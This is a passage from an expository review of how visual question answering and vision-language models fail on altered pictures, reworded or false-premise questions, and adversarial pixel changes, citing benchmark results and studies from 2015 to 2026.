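| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | Half altered so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.87 | 49.05 |
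| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |

The overall average was 17.05%, including the illusions, which had yes/no questions that random guessing would answer correctly half the time. Without them, the average was about 11%. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns in the grids, so the models could not have memorised them. The expectation came instead from the neighbouring cells in the same picture.

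The perfect scores on unaltered subjects show that the models had learned the usual answers, but not that they could count. A model can answer that a Go board has 19 lines without looking at them, and counting 18 or 20 thin lines is hard even without expecting a particular number. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by mostly using small numbers, as in a rabbit with four ears. Each of its 554 pairs has an ordinary picture and an altered one, with a multiple-choice question about the number of parts.

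Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people's majority answers were right 98.9% and 97.5% of the time. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number accounted for 77% of their mistakes. If they had simply been bad at counting, their wrong answers should have been more varied. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones, so an ordinary benchmark can be a poor measure of how well a model counts in unusual pictures.

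The models detected added parts more often than missing ones. They gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when parts had been removed, compared with 22% to 36% when parts had been added. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the usual number evidently came from recognising the subject in the picture.

Vo and colleagues found 2% accuracy for animals, much lower than the 49.5% in CounterCount, but the two figures are hard to compare. CounterCount tested newer models and used multiple-choice questions with four options. Many of its alterations, such as a giraffe with five heads, were also easier to notice than one extra leg.

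### Did the models see the extra leg?

Vo and colleagues examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, to find out where the information was lost. They trained a simple classifier on only the output of the model's vision component, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.71%, about the same as guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. They concluded that the vision component detects the extra leg but the language component overrides that information with memorised knowledge.

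The experiment does show that usable information was present, but the second half of the conclusion needs some care. A classifier that is right 95% of the time provides evidence of roughly 20 to 1. That is enough when five legs are as common as four, as they apparently were in this test, but not when nearly every dog the model has encountered had four. Answering "four" may then be a sensible use of imperfect evidence. The classifier could also have learned to detect traces of the editing instead of counting legs. The complete model also counted poorly when it had no bias toward either number, scoring only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five.

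Weakening the expectation is another way to separate the two causes. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from their pictures, the share of expected answers fell by about 41 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 21 points, so other mistakes replaced about half of the lost expected answers. The effect was more extreme when the researchers showed OpenAI's o4-mini labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It then gave the usual number only 13% of the time, down from 97%, but was right in just 8% of cases, so most of its answers were wrong in some other way. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from about 10% to 61%.

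This suggests that o4-mini saw poorly even without the expectation, while GPT-4.1 could detect many of the extra legs once it was given a reason to check. The results for models that locate objects before counting them are consistent with this. Moondream, a small model with two billion adjustable weights, marks the position of each item and counts the marks. It scored 74% on the animals, where the much larger commercial models had averaged 2%. Molmo, a larger model that can choose whether to mark positions, was right 90% of the time when it did so. Marking each leg forces a model to collect separate evidence for each one, much like the second look at the banana. The method did not work on every kind of picture, since Moondream scored under 2% on the game boards and 0% on the grids.

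Milder measures helped less. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised average accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points. Increasing 14 open models' attention to those parts raised it by 3.3 points. Telling models to rely only on the picture added about two points in tests by Vo and colleagues.

### How far current models have improved

Later scores on the 2025 test vary widely by developer. *Seed2.0*, the Chinese company ByteDance's announcement of its own models, includes results for several competitors. The table combines some of these results with those of Vo and colleagues.

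| Model | Accuracy (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | Vo and colleagues |
| o4-mini | 20.3 | Vo and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 30.7 | Vo and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 | ByteDance |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | ByteDance |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 | ByteDance |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 | ByteDance |

Seed2.0 Pro's score is nearly four times the best result from the original five models, and Gemini's score tripled in one generation. Scores for the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table barely changed. The failure is therefore not inherent in vision-language models, though the scores don't show why some improved. The test has been public since 2025, so a developer could have trained on similar pictures, and a model with a high score may still fail on other kinds of alteration.

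Newer tests suggest that much of the problem remains. In CounterCount, from 2026, the strongest open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, answered correctly about 65% and 62% of the time on the altered pictures, ahead of both commercial models. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered the scores a little. Turning it on for four open models raised their average by 3.8 points.

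The two research teams disagree about the effect of model size. In 2025, Vo and colleagues found that larger open models gave the expected answer more often than smaller ones, which they took as a sign that more knowledge leads to more bias. In CounterCount, larger models did better in every open family except Gemma-3. A larger model has learned more about ordinary animals and also detects more detail, and the balance between the two may have changed in newer models.

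The lowest recent scores come from *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test designed to be difficult. The researchers generated pictures with unexpected objects, materials or numbers of parts, and kept only those about which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a wrong answer. Another group of questions asked about things the picture could not show. Six leading models averaged between 17.8% and 31.3% across the four groups. Because of the selection, these scores are weak evidence of how often models misread unusual pictures in general, but they show that models tend to fail on cases that another model got wrong.

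Models did especially badly on objects in the wrong place. One pair of pictures shows a laboratory with a microscope and the same laboratory with a toaster instead. Models were asked whether each object was in each picture, and passed only if all four answers were right. The best model passed 10% of these cases and the worst none, while random answers would pass about 6%. Commercial models usually named the unexpected object in Vankadaru and DuTell's test with the pirate and the eagle, but that test did not select pictures that had already fooled a model. Current commercial models therefore probably recognise most of the conspicuous objects in odd places, but they are much less reliable at counting the altered parts of something familiar.

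### What people see at a glance

People make the same mistake if they have too little time. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that people can recognise objects out of context but take longer. Vo and colleagues measured the effect by showing 78 people pictures of animals for 0.2 to 2 seconds. Each person saw five ordinary animals and five with an extra leg. The table gives percentages.

| Viewing time (seconds) | Ordinary animals right | Altered animals right | Altered animals given the usual number |
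|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93.33 | 50.00 | 34.44 |
| 0.5 | 98.75 | 70.00 | 17.50 |
| 1.0 | 97.86 | 82.86 | 14.29 |
| 2.0 | 100.00 | 93.75 | 5.00 |

When people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second, they got half of the altered animals wrong, and in about two thirds of those mistakes they gave the usual number of legs. They could recognise a dog in that time but couldn't count its legs, so they relied on what they knew about dogs. With two seconds, they avoided most of these errors. The groups were small, with 16 to 28 people each, but accuracy on altered animals rose with each increase in viewing time.

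Alzahrani and colleagues describe the models roughly as answering at a glance, although a model's picture doesn't disappear after a fifth of a second. Extra time also helps models less reliably than it helps people. In the 2025 tests, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned for longer, then declined, but o4-mini kept improving with time when it could use tools to crop and enlarge the picture. Enlarging the legs may give a model new evidence, which longer reasoning about the same weak impression does not.

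People also had an advantage in the timed test. Half of their pictures were altered, so they could learn to expect extra legs, while a model answered each question with no memory of earlier ones. But this can't explain much of the difference. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned both people and models that some pictures had unrealistic numbers of parts, people's accuracy on the altered pictures hardly changed, at 97.8%, and the models' average rose only to 53.8%.

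## Questions altered to mislead the system

A system can fail on a plain question when the picture is unusual, and changing a few words of the question can make it fail on an ordinary photograph too. Researchers found that the VQA models of the 2010s often missed changes that should have affected the answer and responded to irrelevant ones.

### Oversensitivity, overstability and false premises

A system is oversensitive if it changes its answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not. One model of the period answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" and "green" when the question used the British spelling "colour".

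A system is overstable if it keeps its answer when the meaning of the question changes. One model correctly answered "very" to "How symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" It also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were.

A false premise is an assumption in a question that is not true of the picture. For example, "What color is the bird?" has no right answer if the picture shows only a dog, but a standard VQA model might still answer "red".

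Tests need to cover both oversensitivity and overstability. A system that answers "yes" to everything would pass any test made only of paraphrases, because it never changes its answer. Making a model less sensitive to rewording can also make it more likely to ignore a word that matters.

### Measuring the influence of each word

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues found the bricks example by measuring how much each word contributed to an answer. They studied the fairly simple attention model from *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer*, which scored 61.1% on the VQA v1 validation questions.

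Let F(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer, where x stands for the numbers that represent the words of the question. The gradient, which is how fast F changes when one of a word's numbers changes slightly, can understate that word's influence. When F is already near 1, slight changes to the numbers barely affect it, so the gradient can be close to zero even for a word that determined the answer.

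Integrated gradients, a method that two members of the team had published with another colleague in 2017, avoids this problem. It starts from an empty question, x′, moves gradually to the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way:

influence of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α is the fraction of the way from the empty question to the real one, and the picture stays the same throughout. Suppose the question is a single word, represented by a number that goes from 0 to 1, and that F rises steadily from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and then stays flat. The gradient at the real question is 0, so judging by that alone, we would wrongly conclude that the word had no influence. Along the path, the gradient is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the whole rise in F is attributed to the word. With several words, their influences always add up to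 F(x) − F(x′), the total change in probability.

The most influential words were mostly ones like "what", "how", "there" and "doing", while nouns and other informative words often had very little influence. In the question about the bricks, the model relied on only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", so replacing "symmetrical" did not change its answer. It even answered "very" to "How fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building?"

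Mudrakarta and colleagues then tried a similar change on a large scale. They replaced the subject of each question the model had answered correctly with a noun that usually had little influence, such as "copyrights", "mornings" or "tweet". The model still gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions, on average across ten such nouns. This agrees with the earlier finding that models often reached their answer after processing half the question.

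The figure probably overstates how often the model would ignore a more sensible change of subject, because the researchers chose nouns they knew had little influence. The ideal response is also unclear, since "What color is the tweet?" has no right answer and a model with a fixed answer list has to choose something. A person might guess that the questioner meant the main object in the picture, but would probably also point out the mistake.

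### Did the model rely mainly on the picture?

Mudrakarta and colleagues concluded that the model ignored many words of the question and relied largely on the picture. Their main evidence was that the model kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and 44.3% when they deleted every word.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. With the picture but no question, the model scored about 27% (44.3% of 61.1%), slightly worse than always answering "yes", which scored 29.66% on the test questions of VQA v1. This isn't surprising, since a model can't tell from a photograph what the question is, and "yes" is the best guess when the question could be anything. The 27% may come entirely from such guesses.

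The result for "color" has a similar explanation. Half of the original accuracy is about 31%, four points more than the model scored with an empty question. Questions that begin "what color" make up about 9% of the dataset, and even a simple model had scored 44% on them. If the word "color" let the model answer 40% of these questions correctly, that alone would add 3.6 points.

The question contributed more to accuracy than the picture did. The blind LSTM of 2015, which was given only the question, scored 50.39%, more than 20 points above the model that Mudrakarta and colleagues tested without questions. That gap is too large to ignore, although the comparison isn't exact, because the blind LSTM was trained without pictures, whereas Mudrakarta and colleagues removed the question from a model trained with both.

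They also suggested that the model may have used words such as "color" and "many" to decide what kind of answer the question called for, such as a colour or a number, and then chosen from the few answers of that kind that suited the picture. This more specific explanation fits the evidence better, because the six most influential words were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how", and most of these indicate the kind of answer needed.

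### Empty phrases

If a model relies heavily on a few common words, adding them where they carry no meaning should make it answer wrongly. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested this by putting short phrases in front of every question. Three phrases contained words that strongly influenced the model's answers, and three others, used for comparison, did not. The table gives VQA accuracy in percent. In the "all three" rows, a question counts as correct only if the model answered it correctly with each of the three phrases.

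| Phrase added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1 |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8 |
| "tell me" | 51.3 |
| "answer this" | 55.7 |
| All three phrases above | 46.9 |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7 |
| "in not many words" | 32.5 |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5 |
| All three phrases above | 19.0 |

Starting a question with a phrase that contained influential words lowered the model's accuracy by 26 to 29 points. The comparison phrases lowered it by 5 to 11 points, probably because few training questions began that way. None of these phrases changes what the question means, so the drops show that the model was oversensitive. Its reliance on common words caused this and also made it overstable.

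*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) describes a model that answered "yellow" when asked for the colour of a fruit, but "1" when the question began "in not many words". In VQA questions, "many" usually follows "how" and calls for a number, and the model evidently reacted to the word without its context.

Halbe also tried the phrases on models trained for VizWiz, a dataset of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Putting two of the phrases before each question cut the accuracy of one model, Pythia (a successor to Up-Down), from 53% to 38.16%, close to the 35.43% it scored with no question at all. Pythia labelled 97% of the altered questions unanswerable, up from 58% of the original ones. This may be safer than a wrong answer, but it doesn't help a blind person who wants to know what is in a can.

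### "What" and "which"

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched for changes of wording that led to mistakes but were more ordinary than adding "in not many words" to the start of a question, such as replacing "what" with "which". Their program generated paraphrases by machine translation through Portuguese and French, kept those that scored as equivalent in meaning, and checked which ones changed the model's answer. It then generalised these into rules that apply to many questions.

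The researchers tested a model on Visual7W, a dataset with four answer options per question. The table shows the four rules they used to alter the questions. The last column gives the percentage of all the model's correct answers that became wrong.

| Rule | Example | Answer before and after | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What" to "which" before a noun | Which kind of floor is it? | Wood → marble | 3.9 |
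| "What has" to "what's", and similar | What's been cut? | Cake → pizza | 3.3 |
| "Color" to "colour" | What colour is the tray? | Pink → green | 2.2 |
| "Where is" to "where's", and similar | Where's the jet? | Sky → airport | 2.1 |

Together, the four rules changed more than 10% of the model's answers. Each rule applies to only some of the questions, so the model did worse on those questions than the overall percentage suggests. The cause was mostly the training data, which contained no questions beginning with "which" and was probably written mainly by Americans.

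The program often misjudged whether a rewording kept a question's meaning. Experts who reviewed 20 of its proposed rules for VQA accepted fewer than nine on average, and the researchers used only the four that enough experts had accepted. In another experiment, both people and the program looked for equivalent wordings of 100 correctly answered questions that would change the model's answer. At least one of them succeeded in 52% of the comparisons.

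Retraining fixed most of these errors. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied the four rules to questions that the model had answered correctly, it got 12.6% of them wrong. After they added reworded questions to the training data, it got only 1.4% wrong, and its error rate on ordinary questions hardly changed (45.7% against 44.4%). But they trained and tested with the same four rules, so this doesn't show that the model became less sensitive to other changes of wording.

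### Four wordings of the same question

In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019), Shah, Chen and colleagues used people instead of rules to rephrase questions. Workers wrote three rephrasings of each of 40,504 questions from the VQA v2 validation set, one question per picture. Other workers rejected rephrasings that were ungrammatical or might have a different answer. The resulting test set was called VQA-Rephrasings.

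MUTAN scored 59.08% on the original questions and 46.87% on the rephrased ones. To measure consistency, Shah and colleagues defined a consensus score for groups of k wordings of the same question:

CS(k) = number of groups in which every answer is right ÷ number of groups

An answer counts as correct if at least one of the ten people gave it. If a model answers three of the four wordings correctly, CS(1) is 3/4. It answers both wordings correctly in three of the six possible pairs, so CS(2) is 1/2. CS(3) is 1/4 and CS(4) is 0.

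MUTAN's CS(1) was 56.68% and its CS(4) was 32.76%. If its answers to the four wordings had been independent of each other, CS(4) would have been about 10%. If the wording had made no difference, CS(4) would have equaled CS(1). The actual CS(4) was roughly halfway between these two values.

The team also proposed a way to train models to be more consistent without collecting more questions. The VQA model first answers a question. A second network then generates a new question from the picture and that answer, and the VQA model answers the new question too. Training minimises

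L = L_answer + λ₁ L_question + λ₂ L_cycle

L_answer is the usual loss on the original question. L_question is high if the generated question differs from the original, and L_cycle is high if the model's answer to the generated question differs from the recorded answer. The researchers called this cycle consistency because the process goes from question to answer, back to a question, and then to another answer.

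Some of the generated questions were poor. When Shah and colleagues trained BAN, a model that combines bilinear pooling with co-attention, on all of them, its accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 69.64% to 66.31%. Accuracy rose to 69.87% when they kept only generated questions that the VQA model answered correctly or that were very similar to the original. They also added the cycle loss only after both networks had trained for a while, since two untrained networks could produce outputs that were consistent but meaningless.

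The table shows results on VQA-Rephrasings in percent, before and after cycle-consistent training.

| | All four wordings right | Accuracy on rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 34.47 → 42.55 | 51.22 → 52.58 |
| Pythia | 39.49 → 44.30 | 54.20 → 55.65 |
| BAN | 39.87 → 48.18 | 55.87 → 56.59 |

The share of questions with all four wordings right rose by five to eight points, but accuracy on the rephrased questions rose by less than two points. The gains can differ because the consensus score depends on how the right answers are distributed. For example, if a model answers two questions in four wordings each and gets four of the eight answers right, CS(4) is 50% when those four all belong to one question and 0% when they are split evenly between the two. So the training mainly made the models more consistently right or wrong on each question, and only slightly increased the number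 of right answers. This is still useful, because a person who rephrases a question and gets a different answer can't tell which one to believe.

### Questions that do not fit the picture

VQA v1 contains almost no questions with false premises, because workers wrote the questions while looking at the picture. Ray, Christie and colleagues pointed out in *Question Relevance in VQA* (2016) that real users would not always ask questions that suited the picture. Some questions need no picture, and a VQA system answered one of these, "What is the capital of Argentina?", with "fire hydrant".

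General questions were easy to detect because their grammar tends to differ from that of ordinary VQA questions. "Do dogs fly?" is about dogs in general, while "Does this bird fly?" refers to something in view. An LSTM that received only the part of speech of each word, such as "pronoun" or "verb", separated the two kinds with 92% accuracy.

Questions with false premises were harder to detect. To collect examples, Ray and colleagues paired pictures with random VQA questions and asked workers whether each question applied to its picture; 79% did not. The researchers first tried to detect these questions from the VQA model's uncertainty, reasoning that a model should be unsure about a question that makes no sense for the picture. The best version was only 64% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. One likely reason is the language prior, which can make a model confident that a bird is red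 when the picture has no bird.

A better method used a captioning system retrained to write questions. The system generated a question to suit the picture, and another network compared it with the user's question. This method reached 74.58%, and comparing the user's question with an ordinary caption did almost as well.

Workers who compared two versions of a VQA system preferred the one with these detectors 66% of the time and the one that always answered 2% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. About 82% of the questions in this study were irrelevant to the picture, which favoured the detectors. But workers also preferred the version with detectors on relevant questions, by 23% to 5%. The two versions gave identical answers unless a detector rejected the question, so this preference must have come from relevant questions that were wrongly rejected. Apparently people would rather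 have an unnecessary refusal than a wrong answer.

Random pairing made many false premises obvious. A question about the colour of a fork might come with a picture of a man playing baseball. Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues (2017), in *The Promise of Premise*, made the task harder by choosing pictures in which only one premise was false. They used a program to extract the premises of each question. "What brand of racket is the man holding?" implies that there is a man, that there is a racket, and that the man is holding it. They then searched for the picture most similar to the original that lacked one of the objects or had an object with a different property. For the fork question, they found a picture of a meal with chopsticks.

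Their dataset has 53,911 questions, each with a picture that it fits and one that it doesn't, so a blind model, which sees only the question, can't score above 50%, unlike on TDIUC's absurd questions. The best detector scored 75.31% by comparing the question and its premises with an automatic caption rather than the picture itself. On premises about properties, such as the colour of an object, no model scored above 62%.

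Knowing which premise is false would let a system reply "There is no cat" instead of just refusing to answer. Mahendru and colleagues trained a model to judge each premise separately, but its accuracy was only 61%. They also turned premises into extra training questions, so that "Where is the pink hat?" produced "Is there a hat in the image?" and similar questions. This raised the plain LSTM model's score by about one point on C-VQA, the split that tests new combinations of familiar concepts, but slightly lowered the scores of two of the three other models. None of the new questions had the answer "no", so models got no practice in noticing that something was missing.

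Models could learn to decline questions when the training data included that option. Many VizWiz questions are unanswerable because the photograph is blurred or shows the wrong thing. Halbe gave Pythia questions about objects that did not appear in any of the validation pictures, and it labelled more than 90% of them unanswerable. It usually did the same when he changed a question's meaning by replacing words, whereas the 2017 model had mostly kept its answer. Part of this was a general tendency, since Pythia also labelled 58% of the ordinary questions unanswerable. Still, the results support the view that the fixed answer list and the training data, more than the networks themselves, kept earlier models from rejecting such questions.

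### Answers that contradict each other

A model's answers can also contradict each other. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, argued that a model that answers "red" to "What color is the rose?" should lose credit if it answers "no" to "Is the rose red?" They wrote a program that takes a question and its answer and generates new questions whose answers logically follow, and human judges found these well formed and valid. As with the rewording rules, adding such questions to the training data made models more consistent. Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, used the example of a red balloon to describe the same problem and built a dataset, ConVQA, to measure it.

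These tests can be hard to interpret. A model that answered "yes" to every yes/no question would be perfectly consistent on questions like the one about the rose, so a good test also needs questions whose correct answer is "no," such as "Is the rose blue?" A model can also be consistently wrong, for example by calling a white rose red both times. As GQA had shown, even a model that cannot see the image can give fairly consistent answers.

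One solution is to combine consistency and correctness in a single score. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) uses their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

overall score = 2 × correctness × consistency ÷ (correctness + consistency)

A model with 90% consistency and 30% correctness has an ordinary average of 60% but a harmonic mean of only 45%.

### Questions people wrote to fool models

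Rules and templates can reveal only the weaknesses their designers thought of. In 2021, two teams instead asked people to invent questions that a model would answer wrongly. For the AdVQA dataset, people tried out questions about a picture on one of the best VQA models. The other team built a similar dataset, AVQA, over three rounds and found that people without special expertise could easily fool the leading models. The models of the time did much worse on both datasets than on VQA v2, where Alibaba's system passed the human score in the same year.

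The low scores show that near-human performance on VQA v2 depended on the kind of questions in that dataset. They don't measure how often a model would get ordinary questions wrong, because people looked for questions that a particular model couldn't answer correctly.

### Left, right and the order of words

Vision-language models have seen far more varied language than the VQA models had, so they should cope better with "which" and "colour". But some open models from 2023 and 2024 were still sensitive to very simple changes. In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested three of them, with 7 to 11 billion adjustable weights, on a benchmark called TableTest. Its 4,032 main pictures each show two objects side by side on a table. When shown each object alone, all three models could name it with at least 96% accuracy.

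One question took the form "Is A to the left of, or to the right of B?", where A is the object on the left. The researchers also swapped the two options, the two objects, or both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models.

| Object asked about | "Left" offered first | "Right" offered first |
|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 66 |
| B | 70 | 88 |

Accuracy was about 20 points higher when the correct option came first. To test whether the models simply repeated the first option, Khemlani and colleagues added "inside of" to the beginning or end of the list. The models did not do worse when it came first, so this explanation seems incomplete. Llama 3.2, the largest of the three models, did well on every version of the question, so the overall pattern came from the other two.

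InstructBLIP, the smallest model, was overstable on another task, which was to complete "A is to the ___ of B" and "B is to the ___ of A". It was right 92% of the time on the first but only 12% on the second, evidently because it filled in "left" nearly every time, whichever object came first.

When Khemlani and colleagues replaced the picture with two sentences that stated where each object was, the other two models scored at least 85% on every kind of question. With the picture, they scored as low as 26%. The models could therefore usually understand the questions but had trouble connecting the words to the picture. These models were fairly small, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

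### Instructions for robots

Sensitivity to wording matters more when a system acts on its answer. Vision-language-action models control a robot based on a camera image and an instruction. Developers build them from vision-language models partly in the hope that they will follow instructions however people phrase them. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that they often don't. In simulation, the model π0.5 succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" and "fire up the stove", but only 6% of the time with "turn on the stove" and 2% with "switch on the hot plate". Its predecessor, π0, had trained on rephrased instructions, but its success rate on one task still fell from 69% to 8% when the researchers left out the word "purple" before "eggplant".

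Watts and Cui found these extreme cases by searching through many phrasings. Their comparison of sets of instructions gives a better idea of the typical effect. On tasks that π0.5 had practised, convoluted wording reduced its success rate from 97% to 47%. On tasks it had not practised, the rate was about 50% whether the wording was standard, natural or convoluted, although the best phrasings they found raised it to 66%. They suggest that the model responds to language only where training has taught it to. Other researchers they cite found that some robots given nonsensical instructions carried out the usual movement anyway. Like the VQA model that was misled by empty phrases but ignored "spherical", these models are oversensitive in some situations and overstable in others.

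Watts and Cui changed the instructions rather than retraining the robot models. They had a language model study which phrasings had worked and write 10 to 20 rules, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". Another model then used the rules to rewrite each new instruction before the robot started. On twelve tasks not used to make the rules, this raised π0's success rate by 16% to 27% relative to its original value. Rewriting leaves the robot models sensitive to phrasing, and it can't help if the requested object isn't there. *VLN-NF* (2026) reports that navigating robots told to find a missing object can settle for something similar or search indefinitely. Simply adding a "not found" action can make them give up too early.

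### Getting it right every time

The strongest models now rarely fail on any single simple question, so researchers have begun to measure how often they fail at least once in a series. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 simple tasks in four versions each, and 316 of the 544 questions come with pictures. One question is "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" The versions of a task differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. They require the same skill but may have different answers, so they can reveal both oversensitivity and overstability.

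Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the probability that four answers drawn at random from them are all right is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. This is 1 if all six answers were right, but only 1/3 if one was wrong and 1/15 if two were. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the probability of 16 right answers in a row.

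The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered 86% correctly 16 times in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this second measure, with 92.4%. If every answer had been equally likely to be wrong, independent of the others, the average would have been only about 60%. The errors were therefore concentrated on certain questions, which a model tended to get wrong repeatedly.

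The failures were spread across tasks. When one of the twelve best models made a mistake on a task, it usually did so on only one of the four versions and got the other three right all six times. A model that failed one version was only slightly more likely to fail the others. This suggests that most failures came from the details of one version rather than a missing skill. However, the versions often differed in their pictures as well as their wording, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

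Misreading the picture seems to be a bigger problem than misreading the question. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers of all 18 models they tested, and it attributed 73% to visual errors such as miscounting. In 8% of cases, a model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. These cases are the study's closest match to the overstability seen in 2018. The percentages are approximate because people only spot-checked the classifications.

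The benchmark is also harder than its name suggests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Its scores therefore underestimate how reliable models are on simple questions in general. People who answered the original version of each task were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. Nobody tested whether people could get 16 right in a row. People also fall for false premises. When one of the candidate questions was about an event that never happened, three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty.

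## Pictures altered to mislead the system

Researchers also kept the question fixed and altered the picture. Some created "adversarial" pictures by changing pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Others made visible edits that did not change the right answer, such as removing a bowl from a kitchen when the question was about the type of room. Later, researchers wrote misleading words in the scene, such as "iPod" on a note stuck to an apple. Pixel changes and visible edits could both mislead the VQA models of the 2010s, but written words became a serious weakness only when models learned to read.

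### Finding an adversarial picture

Training calculates how the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker who has a copy of the model can hold the weights fixed and do the same calculation for the pixels. The resulting gradient shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to make a chosen wrong answer more probable. The attacker changes all the pixels slightly, recalculates the gradient, and repeats the process until the model gives that answer.

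Tiny changes can have a large effect because a picture has so many pixels. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose that changing any one of them by 1 in the right direction raises the wrong answer's logit by 0.0001 relative to the correct answer's. Changing all of them this way raises the relative logit by about 15, which multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by more than three million. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving it by about 0.04. Real models are less regular, so attackers take many small steps.

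Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, applied the method to VQA. For an original picture x and a target answer t, they looked for an altered picture x′ that minimises

L(t) + λ₁ (τ − L(p)) + λ₂ max(0, d(x′, x) − B + ε)

L(t) is the usual loss for the target answer. The middle term lowers the probability of p, the model's current answer, and disappears once p is the target. The constant τ keeps this term from becoming negative. The last term penalises pictures that differ too much from the original. Here d is the root mean square difference in pixel values, B is the limit, which the researchers set at 20, and ε is a small safety margin. The average difference was below 10, and they found it hard to tell the altered pictures from the originals by eye.

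### Attacks on two VQA models

Xu and colleagues attacked two models that used attention. One was the bilinear pooling model that had won the 2016 VQA challenge, and the other was N2NMN, which assembles a different network for each question from smaller parts. The researchers wanted to know whether attention or a structure that changes with the question would protect a model, since earlier attacks had mostly targeted plain image classifiers.

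For 100 pictures with questions that both models had answered correctly, the researchers chose a plausible wrong answer by hand. By altering the pictures, they made both models give that answer every time. In a larger test, they combined 6,000 questions and answers from the VQA dataset with five pictures. They succeeded in 94% to 96% of cases, and some of the failures were near misses, such as "left" instead of "to left".

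The choice of picture hardly affected whether the attack worked. When the researchers tried ten pairs of question and target answer on 5,000 pictures, nine pairs worked with every picture and the tenth with none. For N2NMN, the pair that failed was "Who manufactured this plane?" with the target answer "japan".

In the published examples, the altered pixels also redirected the models' attention. In one street scene, both models attended to a stop sign in the original picture, but in the altered picture they attended to a street sign and answered that it was a one-way sign. We would expect this, because a model calculates its attention weights from the picture, so an attacker can also use the gradient to work out how to change them.

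### Which wrong answers an attacker could force

The language prior limited the attacks. When Xu and colleagues chose target answers that made no sense for the question, such as a colour for a "how many" question, they succeeded only 7.8% of the time against the bilinear pooling model and 4.6% against N2NMN. For example, they could not make the bilinear pooling model answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?" After the attack, the model's most probable answer was "yes", at only 4.2%.

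The researchers first asked each model "What sport is this?" about 5,000 ordinary pictures and recorded its answers. They could then alter a single picture to give any recorded answer a substantial probability, and the more common answers tended to be easier to force. N2NMN gave fewer different answers than the bilinear pooling model, which may be why it was slightly harder to attack.

So the models' reliance on the question, which made them guess, also limited how an attacker could mislead them, but it gave little protection. An attacker could still choose among the plausible wrong answers, and the failed attack with "partly" left the model answering "yes" when asked which animal was in the picture.

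### Removing irrelevant objects

Pasting an elephant into a living room had disturbed object detectors, but it also made the scene strange. In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) removed ordinary objects, which usually leaves an ordinary scene. They used COCO's object outlines to find objects that neither the question nor its answer mentioned. They excluded large objects and those that overlapped much with anything relevant, and used only questions to which all ten people had given the same answer. An image-generating network then erased the object and filled in the background.

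They tested a plain LSTM model, the attention model from *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer*, and a compositional model that breaks a question into steps. The first row of the table gives percentages for the original pictures, and the other rows give percentages for about 108,000 edited ones.

| | Plain | Attention | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original pictures | 60.21 | 70.26 | 66.04 |
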